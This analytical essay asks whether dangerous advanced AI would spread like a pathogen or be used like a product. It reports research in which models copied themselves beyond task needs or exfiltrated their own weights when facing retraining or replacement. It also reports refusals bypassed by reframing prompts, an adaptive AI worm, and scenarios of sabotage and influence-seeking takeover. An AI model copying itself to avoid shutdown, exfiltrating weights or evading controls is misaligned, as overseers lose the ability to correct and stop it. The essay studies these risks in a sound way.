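# Would dangerous advanced AI resemble a pathogen or useful software?

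## What does it mean to compare dangerous AI to a pathogen or to a product?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, program and operate computers came into wide use within a few years, and governments and companies now argue, often by analogy, about how to restrict the most capable ones. Some people compare dangerous AI to a deadly virus, which a laboratory keeps sealed off. Others compare it to cars or office software, which people use every day while regulators try to make them safer. It matters which comparison fits because the two lead to different laws.

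On the pathogen view, dangerous AI would spread by itself, and people should isolate it before release. Software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. A system that operated computers well enough could copy itself, and each copy could make more. Once copies run on machines that nobody watches, removing one leaves the rest, so the best chance of stopping the system comes before the first copy gets out. Suppose a company tests a new system on a closed network and sets it to look for security flaws. The system finds one in the gateway to the internet. Over a weekend it copies itself to a server rented with stolen card details and starts spreading to other machines. When the staff shut down the original on Monday, the copies keep running. Someone who finds this story plausible will put most effort into containment, which means keeping something dangerous inside a guarded place or network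 so that it cannot act outside.

On the product view, dangerous AI would be widely used software that causes harm through its use. Companies build AI to sell it or work with it, and a system locked in a laboratory earns nothing and helps hardly anyone. AI will therefore go into offices, homes and public services, bringing its dangers along with its benefits. Any isolation will end once somebody wants the benefits badly enough. Suppose a hospital group buys an assistant that reads patients' records and orders their medicines. It works well, and after two years the staff have stopped checking its orders. Then an update makes it misjudge doses for patients with weak kidneys, in every hospital at once. This happens without any copy escaping, because each one runs where a customer wanted it. Switching the assistant off would also stop the pharmacies.

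The main difference between the stories is that the system copies itself in the weekend story, while people install it in the hospital story because they like it. Both could be true of one system, and a person can hold the pathogen view about one danger and the product view about another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. This is good evidence that useful AI does not stay in the laboratory, but weaker evidence about dangerous AI, because the figure counts users of systems that companies had already decided to release.

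### The basic terms

The system in the first story mainly had to move its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can monitor it or switch it off. OpenAI (2020) chose this route for GPT-3, an early commercial language model. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live, cut off uses such as spam and harassment, and planned to widen access gradually. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A developer can release a hosted model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after release, an asymmetry that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats as a defining feature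 of the problem.

Open-weight models have features of both a product and a pathogen. People choose to copy them, as they would a product, but nobody can recall the copies, as with an escaped virus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and adds that users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily. If that gap holds, being able to switch off a hosted model helps for about a year at most, because by then a similar model will be running where no one can switch it off.

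An agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. The Singapore document distinguishes agents from earlier systems because agents act and directly affect whatever they connect to. For example, an agent with a payment method and a command line may be able to rent a server rather than just describe how, as a chatbot would. Self-replication is when an agent sets up a working copy of a model and its tools on another machine. This takes more than moving a file, because the new machine must have the memory and processors to run the model, and the copy needs its tools to do anything further.

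Evidence about any of this can concern capability, which is whether a system can do something if it tries, or propensity, which is whether it tends to try. People easily confuse the two. The distinction hardly arises for a virus, because a smallpox virus that can enter a cell does so. But an AI model might be able to copy itself and never do so, or do so only under some instructions. A demonstration of capability therefore shows that the weekend story could happen, but not how often it would. Propensity is also harder to measure. In the February safety report, Bengio and colleagues observe that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to behaviour outside it.

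### Where the comparisons came from

People proposed isolating AI before any AI existed that would need it. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, began *AI-Box Experiments*, an email to a discussion list, with a proposal he expected readers to recognise. The AI would be kept in "sealed hardware", with a single channel to its programmers, until they were convinced that it was safe. People now call this boxing. Yudkowsky thought the human guard was the weak point, since an AI cleverer than people could talk its way out. That year he played the AI in two text chats, each at least two hours long, with volunteers who could refuse to release it. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, reports that he persuaded a guard to let the AI out. He never published how he did it, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

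Biology supplied a more practical model in its four biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the organism. The US manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* ranks the levels by the protection they give to staff, the environment and the community. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its safety policy in September 2023, it loosely based its "AI Safety Levels" on them. The same announcement also used the product comparison, likening the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a sale. AI was already on sale by 2020, so nobody had to propose that comparison. OpenAI explained that the revenue would help pay for its research.

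### Manheim and his commenters

David Manheim, who writes about catastrophic risks, thinks the biological comparison does more harm than good. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he describes three differences between the two risks. One is the attack surface, meaning all the points at which a threat can do damage. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved under attack for a very long time, and are very heavily researched. AI could do damage through bodies too, but also through computer networks, political institutions, infrastructure and markets, few of which developed under comparable attack.

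His second difference is mitigation. The world has partly effective systems against pandemics, a treaty that bans biological weapons, and decades of work on laboratory accidents, backed by yearly health spending that he generously puts in the tens of trillions of dollars. For AI mitigation, he counted at most a few thousand people and perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year. His third difference is standards. Doctors and laboratories know what they must report and to whom, and researchers mostly accept safety rules because careless researchers may catch the disease. AI developers had no such reporting system when he wrote, and many resisted having one.

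Of these differences, the attack surface is a property of the threat itself, but funding and reporting rules depend on the institutions around it, which can change. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in the preceding year, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law. A lack of standards for AI is also a poor reason to stop learning from a field that has them. Manheim partly concedes this when he concludes that the differences call for caution but are not, on their own, a reason to reject parallel methods.

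Manheim's commenters first challenged the biology. One pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that those hosts are much like human bodies in the relevant way. Another doubted that anyone understands immunology well, since an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine will set off an autoimmune reaction would have to run laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim's reply is better than his original point. Biologists may be unable to predict the result, but they have an accepted and expensive procedure for finding it out. With AI, he argued, no one can verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about later misuse. This difference looks larger now than it did then, because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

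A commenter going by Steve objected to the whole form of the argument, denying that one can judge a comparison by adding up similarities and subtracting differences. Whether Steve and David are alike, for example, depends on the purpose of the comparison. They are extremely alike in a conversation about animal anatomy, but perhaps not at all alike in one about films. How good a comparison is depends on whether the two things are similar in the respect that the inference relies on.

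Manheim replied that ideal reasoners might work this way, but the people he hears do not. He accepted narrow claims, such as that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against anything that grows exponentially, but rejected sweeping ones, such as that AI needs to be regulated like pathogens. He also offered to soften his title to "Biorisk is *Often* an Unhelpful Analogy", which Steve thought was an improvement. This suggests that by the end they disagreed mostly about how carelessly other people talk.

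Steve is right about the logic, and comparisons should be tested by his rule, which is to name the inference and then check whether the two things are alike in the respect it depends on. Two of Manheim's points still hold under this rule. AI has no single kind of host that doctors could vaccinate, and it has no equivalent of the clinical trial. Both points support isolating dangerous AI, since the case for containment is stronger if defenders cannot protect the targets and testers cannot certify the system. They undermine the comforting use of the pathogen comparison, in which society lets the AI out and then copes, as it has coped with diseases.

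### Four questions for any dangerous thing

Following that rule means replacing "Is AI like a virus?" with questions about the specific features that restrictions depend on. Four such questions cover most of the disagreement between the two views.

If a dangerous AI can spread without anyone choosing to copy it, rules addressed to sellers and users will miss much of the danger, since the spread does not pass through them. The more valuable the AI is outside containment, the more is lost by isolating it and the more people will work to end its isolation. If no one can withdraw it after release, every precaution that depends on controlling the AI itself has to come before release. A good defence can make up for failed containment if it reaches the people exposed before the harm does.

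In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his post, Manheim agreed that many of the differences disappear if one compares AI with threats to computer security instead of disease. The table therefore includes a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, as a test case between a virus and an ordinary product.

| | Smallpox virus | Classic computer worm | Spreadsheet program |
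|---|---|---|---|
| Does it spread without anyone choosing to copy it? | Yes, from person to person | Yes, from machine to machine | No, people install it |
| Is it valuable outside containment? | No | No, except perhaps to its author | Yes, that is where all its value lies |
| Can anyone withdraw it after release? | No, health workers have to stop each chain of infection | No, owners have to clean their own machines | Partly: a provider can switch off a hosted version, while installed copies remain |
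| Can anyone protect those exposed in time? | Often, if vaccine reaches them within a few days | Sometimes, if owners install the repair before the worm arrives | Usually, since people can check results and correct errors |

Smallpox is the easy case for isolation, as much because it is useless as because it is deadly. Since the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, locking up the remaining virus has deprived the public of almost nothing, because nobody outside a few laboratories has a use for it. Its harm is also more preventable than people tend to assume, because there is a vaccine that helps even shortly after exposure. A spreadsheet program, by contrast, would be pointless in a sealed room, so people put up with the errors and check the figures, even though a wrong formula can cost a company a great deal of money. The worm is like smallpox in nearly all these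 respects although it is software, so being software does not by itself make a thing a product in the relevant sense.

None of the three things in the table gets a clear yes to both of the first two questions. Almost nobody wants the two that spread by themselves, and the one people want stays where they put it. But something can be wanted and also spread by itself. Many invasive plants were first bought for gardens by people who admired them.

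## Why might dangerous AI spread like a pathogen?

Unlike a virus, an AI system that can copy itself may never do so. Anyone who holds the pathogen view therefore has to explain why it would, when nobody had told it to. The usual explanation starts from shutdown:

1. A system that pursues a long-term goal has reason to avoid shutdown, because afterwards it can do nothing more for the goal.
2. Copies protect against shutdown, since a copy with the same goal carries on when the original stops.
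3. Copying software is cheap.
4. To stop the system, people then have to find and disable every copy.
5. One release may therefore be irreversible, so prevention has to come first.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a bank account and five years to build an online shop. Even if nobody tells the agent to stay running, it can work out that it will miss its target if the company cancels the project in the second year, and that a copy of itself on a rented server could keep the shop open. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized this reasoning as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

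Boudry himself thinks the argument relies on contested assumptions about how a system's intelligence relates to its motives. The shop agent might understand that cancellation would end its work and still do nothing to prevent it, just as a temporary worker may know that a contract ends in June and not try to extend it. Even Stephen Omohundro, an early supporter of the argument, allowed for exceptions. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* quotes him as expecting AIs to have a strong drive to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". This is a large exception, since developers do try to construct them otherwise.

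An AI also needs a lasting goal to have a reason to copy itself. A chatbot that answers one question loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards. But Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that developers are training models to work alone on longer and longer tasks, which strengthens the argument. Even an AI with a lasting goal may have a stronger reason not to copy itself. If the company finds an unauthorised copy, it will probably shut down both the copy and the original, so a careful agent might do better by keeping to the rules.

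A system could also copy itself without any concern for survival. *Landmark new METR report*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, traces the motive to training, because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they find, or at least for appearing to have solved them. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent with that habit might start extra copies of itself because they help it finish a task. This is only loose support, because cheating on a test is very different from setting up a copy on a stranger's server.

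### METR's threat model

METR had already made the worry about copying testable. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a system's ability to do four things: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; use that money to get more computing power; install its weights and tools on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

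The list leaves out escape because someone might leak or steal the weights, and METR wanted the definition to cover what the system could do after that. The main concern was that nobody could then estimate an upper limit on the danger. Testers can estimate what one system will do over an afternoon, but not what a million copies could do over several years, while those copies might earn money for more copies or train better successors. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage.

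The agents of 2023 were far from able to spread this way. METR gave four of them 12 tasks, and they completed only the easiest. One agent, told to obtain a student's university password with a fake email, researched a different person with the same name. Agents also refused some steps, and the staff rewrote those refusals so the run could continue, because they were measuring what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do. Capability has since improved a great deal. Air and colleagues showed models hacking weakly defended servers and installing working copies of themselves there.

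In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. Meanwhile, AI companies were giving replication lower priority. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first listed it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Models' measured ability to replicate rose over the same period, so a decline in ability can hardly explain the lower priority.

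### Hendrycks's selection argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) raises a similar worry without assuming that any system plans its own survival. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful ones more.

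An office owner with two AI systems is more likely to get rid of one that is easy to switch off than one so tied into daily work that switching it off would cause chaos. If this happens in enough offices, most of the systems still running will be hard to remove, even though no person or system planned it. Hendrycks adds that being able to copy itself onto other computers would give a system an advantage.

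But people do most of the copying in this argument. Hendrycks's own example is the Chrome browser, which spread because users preferred it to Internet Explorer. He expects many useful systems to multiply gradually, and thinks this is more likely than a single system escaping from a laboratory. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and warns that AIs could become embedded in society in ways that people cannot reverse. As with the hospital assistant, this would happen because people depended on the AIs, even if there were no hidden copies. The selection argument therefore supports the product view at least as much as the pathogen view.

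Boudry and Friederich object that AI development is more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. Livestock breeders compete with one another but can still select for docile animals, and developers can likewise select for obedient models. Developers also borrow from competitors and redesign whole systems at once, while natural selection mostly works through small inherited changes. This is a good reply as long as the breeder can see the trait, but a company cannot always tell that a model is deceptive as a farmer can tell that a bull is aggressive. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful also helps a system spread.

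Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger. Humans would no longer be breeding them, and the copies that were best at avoiding removal would leave the most descendants. In Quillette, Boudry reports that the researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, and think that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Selection also needs variation. Most computer viruses, as Boudry and Friederich note, make identical copies and so do not evolve, but AI systems that modified themselves would. Selection might therefore make escaped AI more dangerous, but it gives little reason to expect AI to escape in the first place.

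### Do AI systems try to copy themselves?

Both arguments are about what systems will tend to do, and researchers have begun to test this. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service, counting twice the three that ran both with and without extended reasoning. The service ran on a cluster of machines that shared work, and the models had permission to start more copies of themselves on it. The instructions didn't mention copying. In one setting, requests piled up and the model had to bring the service back to a healthy speed. In another, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service and the model had to keep it available. Each model had ten trials in each setting.

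The researchers recorded how often each model made more copies than the task needed, and concluded that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. To reach that figure, they included models that overshot only once or twice. In the full results, 14 of the 21 models overshot at least once under heavy load, but only 7 did so in at least half of their trials. With the removals, 11 overshot at least once and 8 did so in at least half of their trials.

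The threat of removal did not affect all models the same way either. Claude Sonnet 4 never overshot under heavy load but did so in nine of ten trials when the service was under threat. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model, overshot in ten trials under heavy load and in none under threat.

The instructions probably produced most of this behavior. In the removal setting, the prompt gave the model the "primary mission" of keeping the service available, and the researchers counted the task as complete only if the model set up a new, separate installation of itself. A human engineer with the same instructions would have started more copies too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the same Shanghai laboratory, uses a similar test and describes an unprompted decision to copy as "autonomous intent", which is a strong phrase for choosing an ordinary way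 to do an assigned job. The copies also stayed on a cluster that the model had permission to use. For hosted models, the copy included only the agent's program, which still depended on the provider for the model itself.

One part of the experiment tests the shutdown premise more directly. The researchers told four models in the heavy-load setting not to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. They then kept that ban and added that any model that failed would be shut down and replaced. The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, in which each model made at least one copy.

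| Model | Ordinary task | With the ban | With the ban and the shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The difference in the o4-mini row is one trial in ten, which could easily be chance, and the other three models did not change at all. Zhang and colleagues read that row as a sign that pressure to survive can override a rule. o4-mini also made too many copies in two trials after the threat and in none before it. The ban had a much larger effect than the threat, though not for every model. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly.

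The researchers defend their simple set-up by comparing it to a crash test, and add that many individual developers do give agents this much freedom. Their defence is fair, and the experiment is good evidence that a badly supervised agent may fill a cluster with copies of itself while trying to do its job, though it is poor evidence that models want to survive.

Other experiments more closely resemble an escape. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the control condition the rate was 0.5%. They also cite tests in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In both cases, the researchers had given the models a reason to copy themselves.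 The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### What could stop the spread, or make it unnecessary?

Even a system that tried to spread would need processors to run on, and those for a large model are expensive. But Air and colleagues report that two of the models they copied needed only one data-centre processor, which rents for 1 to 2 dollars an hour. An agent that could earn or steal modest sums could rent one. Breaking into suitable machines would be harder, because few servers on the open internet have such processors. The researchers think finding them is probably the main obstacle now.

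The hardware objection is strongest for the largest models, which are also the ones that worry people most. Air and colleagues suggest that such a system might get around hardware limits by using a smaller model instead. But the smaller model would not really be a copy, since it may lack the abilities that made the original dangerous and may not share the goal that the copying was meant to serve.

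Defenders could also find the copies and cut them off. A spreading agent moves very large files, scans networks and keeps processors busy, all of which people can detect. A cloud company can close a rented account, and the provider of a hosted model can cut off every copy that relies on it. But Air and colleagues note that firms working with AI routinely move large models, so the traffic may look normal. Each copy in their experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. The test machines had no defences, which makes the comparison a little unfair to defenders, but it still suggests that people working by hand would struggle to keep up.

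A capable system might also gain more by staying in its developer's data centre, where it has the best hardware and a staff who keep it running. Outside, it would have to pay for worse machines while people hunted for it. It might therefore do better to run unauthorised copies on the company's own computers, a possibility that METR examined in the 2026 report that 80,000 Hours discusses. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts AI catastrophes by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", roughly a copy that runs outside its developer's controls, wherever the machine is. Preventing copies from leaving the data centre would not stop a rogue copy inside it, so anyone who takes this objection seriously also needs close monitoring inside the data centre.

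An AI could do a great deal of harm without copying itself. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* treats sabotage as a major danger in its own right. For example, an AI that a company trusts to check new software could quietly approve a dangerous flaw, and to do this it would need to stay where the company had put it. This does not undermine the argument that an AI might copy itself to avoid being shut down, but even completely successful containment could leave people exposed to a large share of the danger.

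### Where the likeness to biology fails

An AI agent can choose its targets and change its method. A virus infects whatever cells it happens to reach, and if its way of entering them stops working, only a chance mutation can provide another. Hendrycks makes a similar point about nuclear accidents, in which radiation spreads but does not adapt to get past the people trying to stop it.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype AI worm that runs an open-weight model on machines it has already taken over and uses the model to work out a separate attack for each new target. If one copy fails to get into a machine, another can try a different approach. Air and colleagues saw another kind of flexibility in agents that were supposed to copy a model's weights from one machine to another. Some found the same model on a public website and downloaded it from there, which nobody had suggested.

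An AI agent that can change its methods is harder to defend against than the pathogen comparison implies. Smallpox vaccine worked for so long because the virus kept attacking in the same way. Repairing one flaw in a computer doesn't give lasting protection against an agent that can look for another. Isolation is also harder because the agent can look for a way out, which a virus in a freezer can't do. Clark suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents to hunt the hostile ones, much as white blood cells hunt pathogens.

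In one respect an agent is easier to deal with than a virus, because its developers can influence its behavior through training. When Air and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to break into a server and install a copy of a model there, it refused in 46 of 82 runs. But the open-weight Qwen models refused inconsistently, and the researchers could get round their refusals by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so developers can rely on this advantage only while they control the weights.

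## Why might dangerous AI be a product that everyone uses?

A developer can keep its model's weights perfectly secure and still sell a dangerous system to anyone with a payment card. On the product view, selling access is the more likely route to harm, because customers pay for much the same abilities that make AI dangerous. A bank would pay for a model that finds flaws in its software, and a thief could use the same model to break into the bank. A model that works for weeks without help could manage a company's purchasing or carry out a long fraud. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, but they cannot easily remove only the harmful part of an ability such as programming, because harmful and harmless uses draw on the same skills.

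Owners also have a reason to connect a useful system to other services. A travel assistant that can only write text saves its user a few minutes of searching. If it can also read her calendar, sign in to the airline's website and pay, it can do the whole chore for her. Each connection makes the assistant more useful but also gives it another way to do damage if it is faulty or someone tricks it. The system in the weekend story had to escape through a flaw in a gateway and use stolen card details, whereas the travel assistant's owner gives it internet access and a card herself.

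OpenAI already sells something close to this: personal agents called "dots" that stay on all the time and act without prompting. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot can watch a user's email and calendar, browse on its own cloud computer, sign in to websites with saved passwords and pay for purchases. The user must permit the sign-ins and confirm every payment. These checks make the product a little less convenient, so a company does not always make every connection customers might like.

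Companies sometimes hold back a model they could sell. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which too often departed from its instructions and sometimes took risks without asking the user. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, reports that the next day the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as advanced, five times cheaper and better at following instructions. This counts partly against the view that dangerous AI would be a widely used product, since OpenAI held back the model that looked dangerous. But the fault was visible before the launch, and customers still got most of the ability.

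### How many people use AI?

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million people paid for it. Google and Meta each claim at least a billion monthly users for their assistants, although TVN24 warns against comparing monthly with weekly counts. These are all the companies' own figures.

Government figures for businesses are lower and probably more reliable. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3% had done so in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The figure for 1 November was 25.0%, but by then the Bureau was asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", to comply with an executive order. Large firms use AI more, so counting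 firms understates how many people work where AI is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, put the share at about 40% for firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by number of employees.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 66% of small businesses use AI, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. This is about three times the Census figure for firms with fewer than 50 employees, perhaps partly because the Census question covers only two weeks and so misses occasional users.

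Much of this use is also shallow. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had been through its training programme, and 86% used AI. But The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 18% of those users had fully built it into their core operations. A shop that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements could stop tomorrow with little disruption, unlike the hospital group in the second story. These figures suggest that most firms are still much more like the shop.

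### How can a product do harm?

Some harm comes from customers who get what they asked for. If one ChatGPT user in 100,000 wanted help with a serious fraud, that would be 12,000 people every week. The provider can close the accounts of people it catches and refuse suspicious requests. But a burglar and a locksmith may ask the same question, so refusing more criminals will also mean refusing more honest customers.

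A fault can also reach many users at once, as the wrong doses did in the hospital story. Human staff make different mistakes, so when one pharmacist misjudges a dose, another may notice. Copies of one model share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so using a second copy to check the first helps less than it seems to. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

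Using many different models would limit how far each fault spreads, but it could also make the models harder to understand. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. A single model that everyone uses might therefore have fewer faults, though each remaining fault would reach more people.

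Dependence makes both problems harder to fix. When a firm hands a task to AI, the people who used to do it leave or lose practice, and after a few years the firm may be unable to go back. Suppose the hospital group finds that its assistant misjudges one order in ten thousand. It might sensibly leave the assistant on, because closing the pharmacies would hurt more patients. Texas Border Business reports that in the Chamber's survey, 78% of small businesses that use AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber is a lobby that worries about AI regulation, so it has an interest in such answers, and slower growth is much less serious than closed pharmacies. Still, the answers show who would object if a government tried to switch off a popular system.

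### Christiano's two failures

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is one of the best-known long-run versions of the product view. It describes two ways people could lose control of AI, both of which begin with people using it because it works. Christiano thinks catastrophe probably won't look like the stereotype, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

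The first starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure. A police force can count reported crimes, but the public wants less crime. An AI system told to lower the count might prevent burglaries, or it might hide the police's failures and discourage complaints. People would notice some of these tricks and improve the measure. But Christiano expects people to fall behind as the systems become too complex to follow, until institutions are better at improving their statistics than at serving the public. People would get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

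In one scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because that is how it gets influence, so its developers could not identify it by its results. It would then gain more influence by being useful, for example by making money for its owner or giving sensible advice. Eventually society would rely on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off such a failure, and the influence-seeking systems would then have little reason to keep behaving well.

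People could protect themselves by depending less on automation, but that would be expensive. Christiano adds that they might not see the need in time. If companies are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to frighten people before a large one happens.

The first failure is easier to believe, since it needs only automation and bad targets, and human organisations already distort their work to meet targets. The second happens only if training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often it would. He also says his story assumes fairly broad deployment, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves. With very fast progress, much the same failure could happen inside one laboratory before the public had the product. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failing to align AI (to make it pursue what people intend) makes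 the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI system has to seek power. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human labor.

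A government funded by income tax needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn, and who mostly pay without being forced. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI companies came to pay most of the tax and machines did most of the policing, the government would lose those reasons to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

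Competition would lead everyone to use dangerous AI even if no one wanted that outcome. A firm that has people check every AI decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may go out of business. Countries face the same pressure from each other. The state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state just when it no longer needed them. People might live comfortably for a long time and lose only their influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford either.

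Political influence may not depend so closely on work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians still compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that need everybody else, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose their influence. This is a gap, because people losing their jobs could vote to interrupt that progress while their votes still counted. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Whether that would be enough against a frightened electorate is a guess, and the history of earlier machines gives little guidance.

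### Drexler's services

Someone can expect advanced AI to be a product and worry much less about it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He said in a 2018 EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that "agents are not central, they are products". He expected companies to automate one task after another, including the development of new AI, until AI services covered nearly everything people wanted done. He gave translation as an example of a service that could become better than any human translator and still be safe.

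If Drexler is right, nobody needs to build one general agent with lasting goals, and the previous section's argument from shutdown applies to few systems. Drexler called the picture "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), so it is partly advice about what to build. His report has a chapter on the "ample risks" of AI services, which include helping bad actors, producing addictive applications and making dangerous agents easier to develop.

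Drexler's description has held up less well than his advice. According to Mediasat, dots are general assistants that stay on and act unprompted, and OpenAI's head of the project calls them essential to ChatGPT's future. Customers apparently want one agent that handles many tasks. But a dot that books a flight and asks before paying is still doing a bounded job, so Drexler's description fits part of the market.

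Drexler disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues most directly about who will make decisions. He holds that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A chief executive who can get ten good plans in a minute loses almost nothing by taking an afternoon to choose one. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may go on choosing, but think the choice could come to mean little. Politicians might still vote on laws after asking AI what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means. The same office could fit either description, depending on whether the person choosing could still recognise a bad plan.

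### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI normal as a description of today's systems, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that people should not treat AI as a separate species that is about to become superintelligent.

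Much of the case rests on how slowly technology spreads. In his slides, Narayanan separates inventions, such as language models, from the products that people build on them, such as an AI code editor. He separates both from the time people take to adopt the products and change their habits. A sudden improvement in the laboratory still has to pass through these slower stages before it changes the economy. Two weeks after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor added in *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. The label is easy to misread, and in September 2025 they published a guide to what they had meant. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar stresses that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

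The adoption figures partly support them. ChatGPT gained users very quickly, but businesses have adopted AI more slowly, and few of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had rebuilt their operations around it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not show AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. That is correct, and a few years of data cannot settle whether it will.

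Slow adoption is also a poor answer to Christiano or to Kulveit and colleagues, because the disasters they describe happen slowly too. It helps only if people use the extra time to notice and correct what is going wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident than the others that people will. All of them expect AI's benefits and harms to come through people's use of it, so people can share the product view and still disagree widely about how dangerous AI is.

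### Can people recall a dangerous product?

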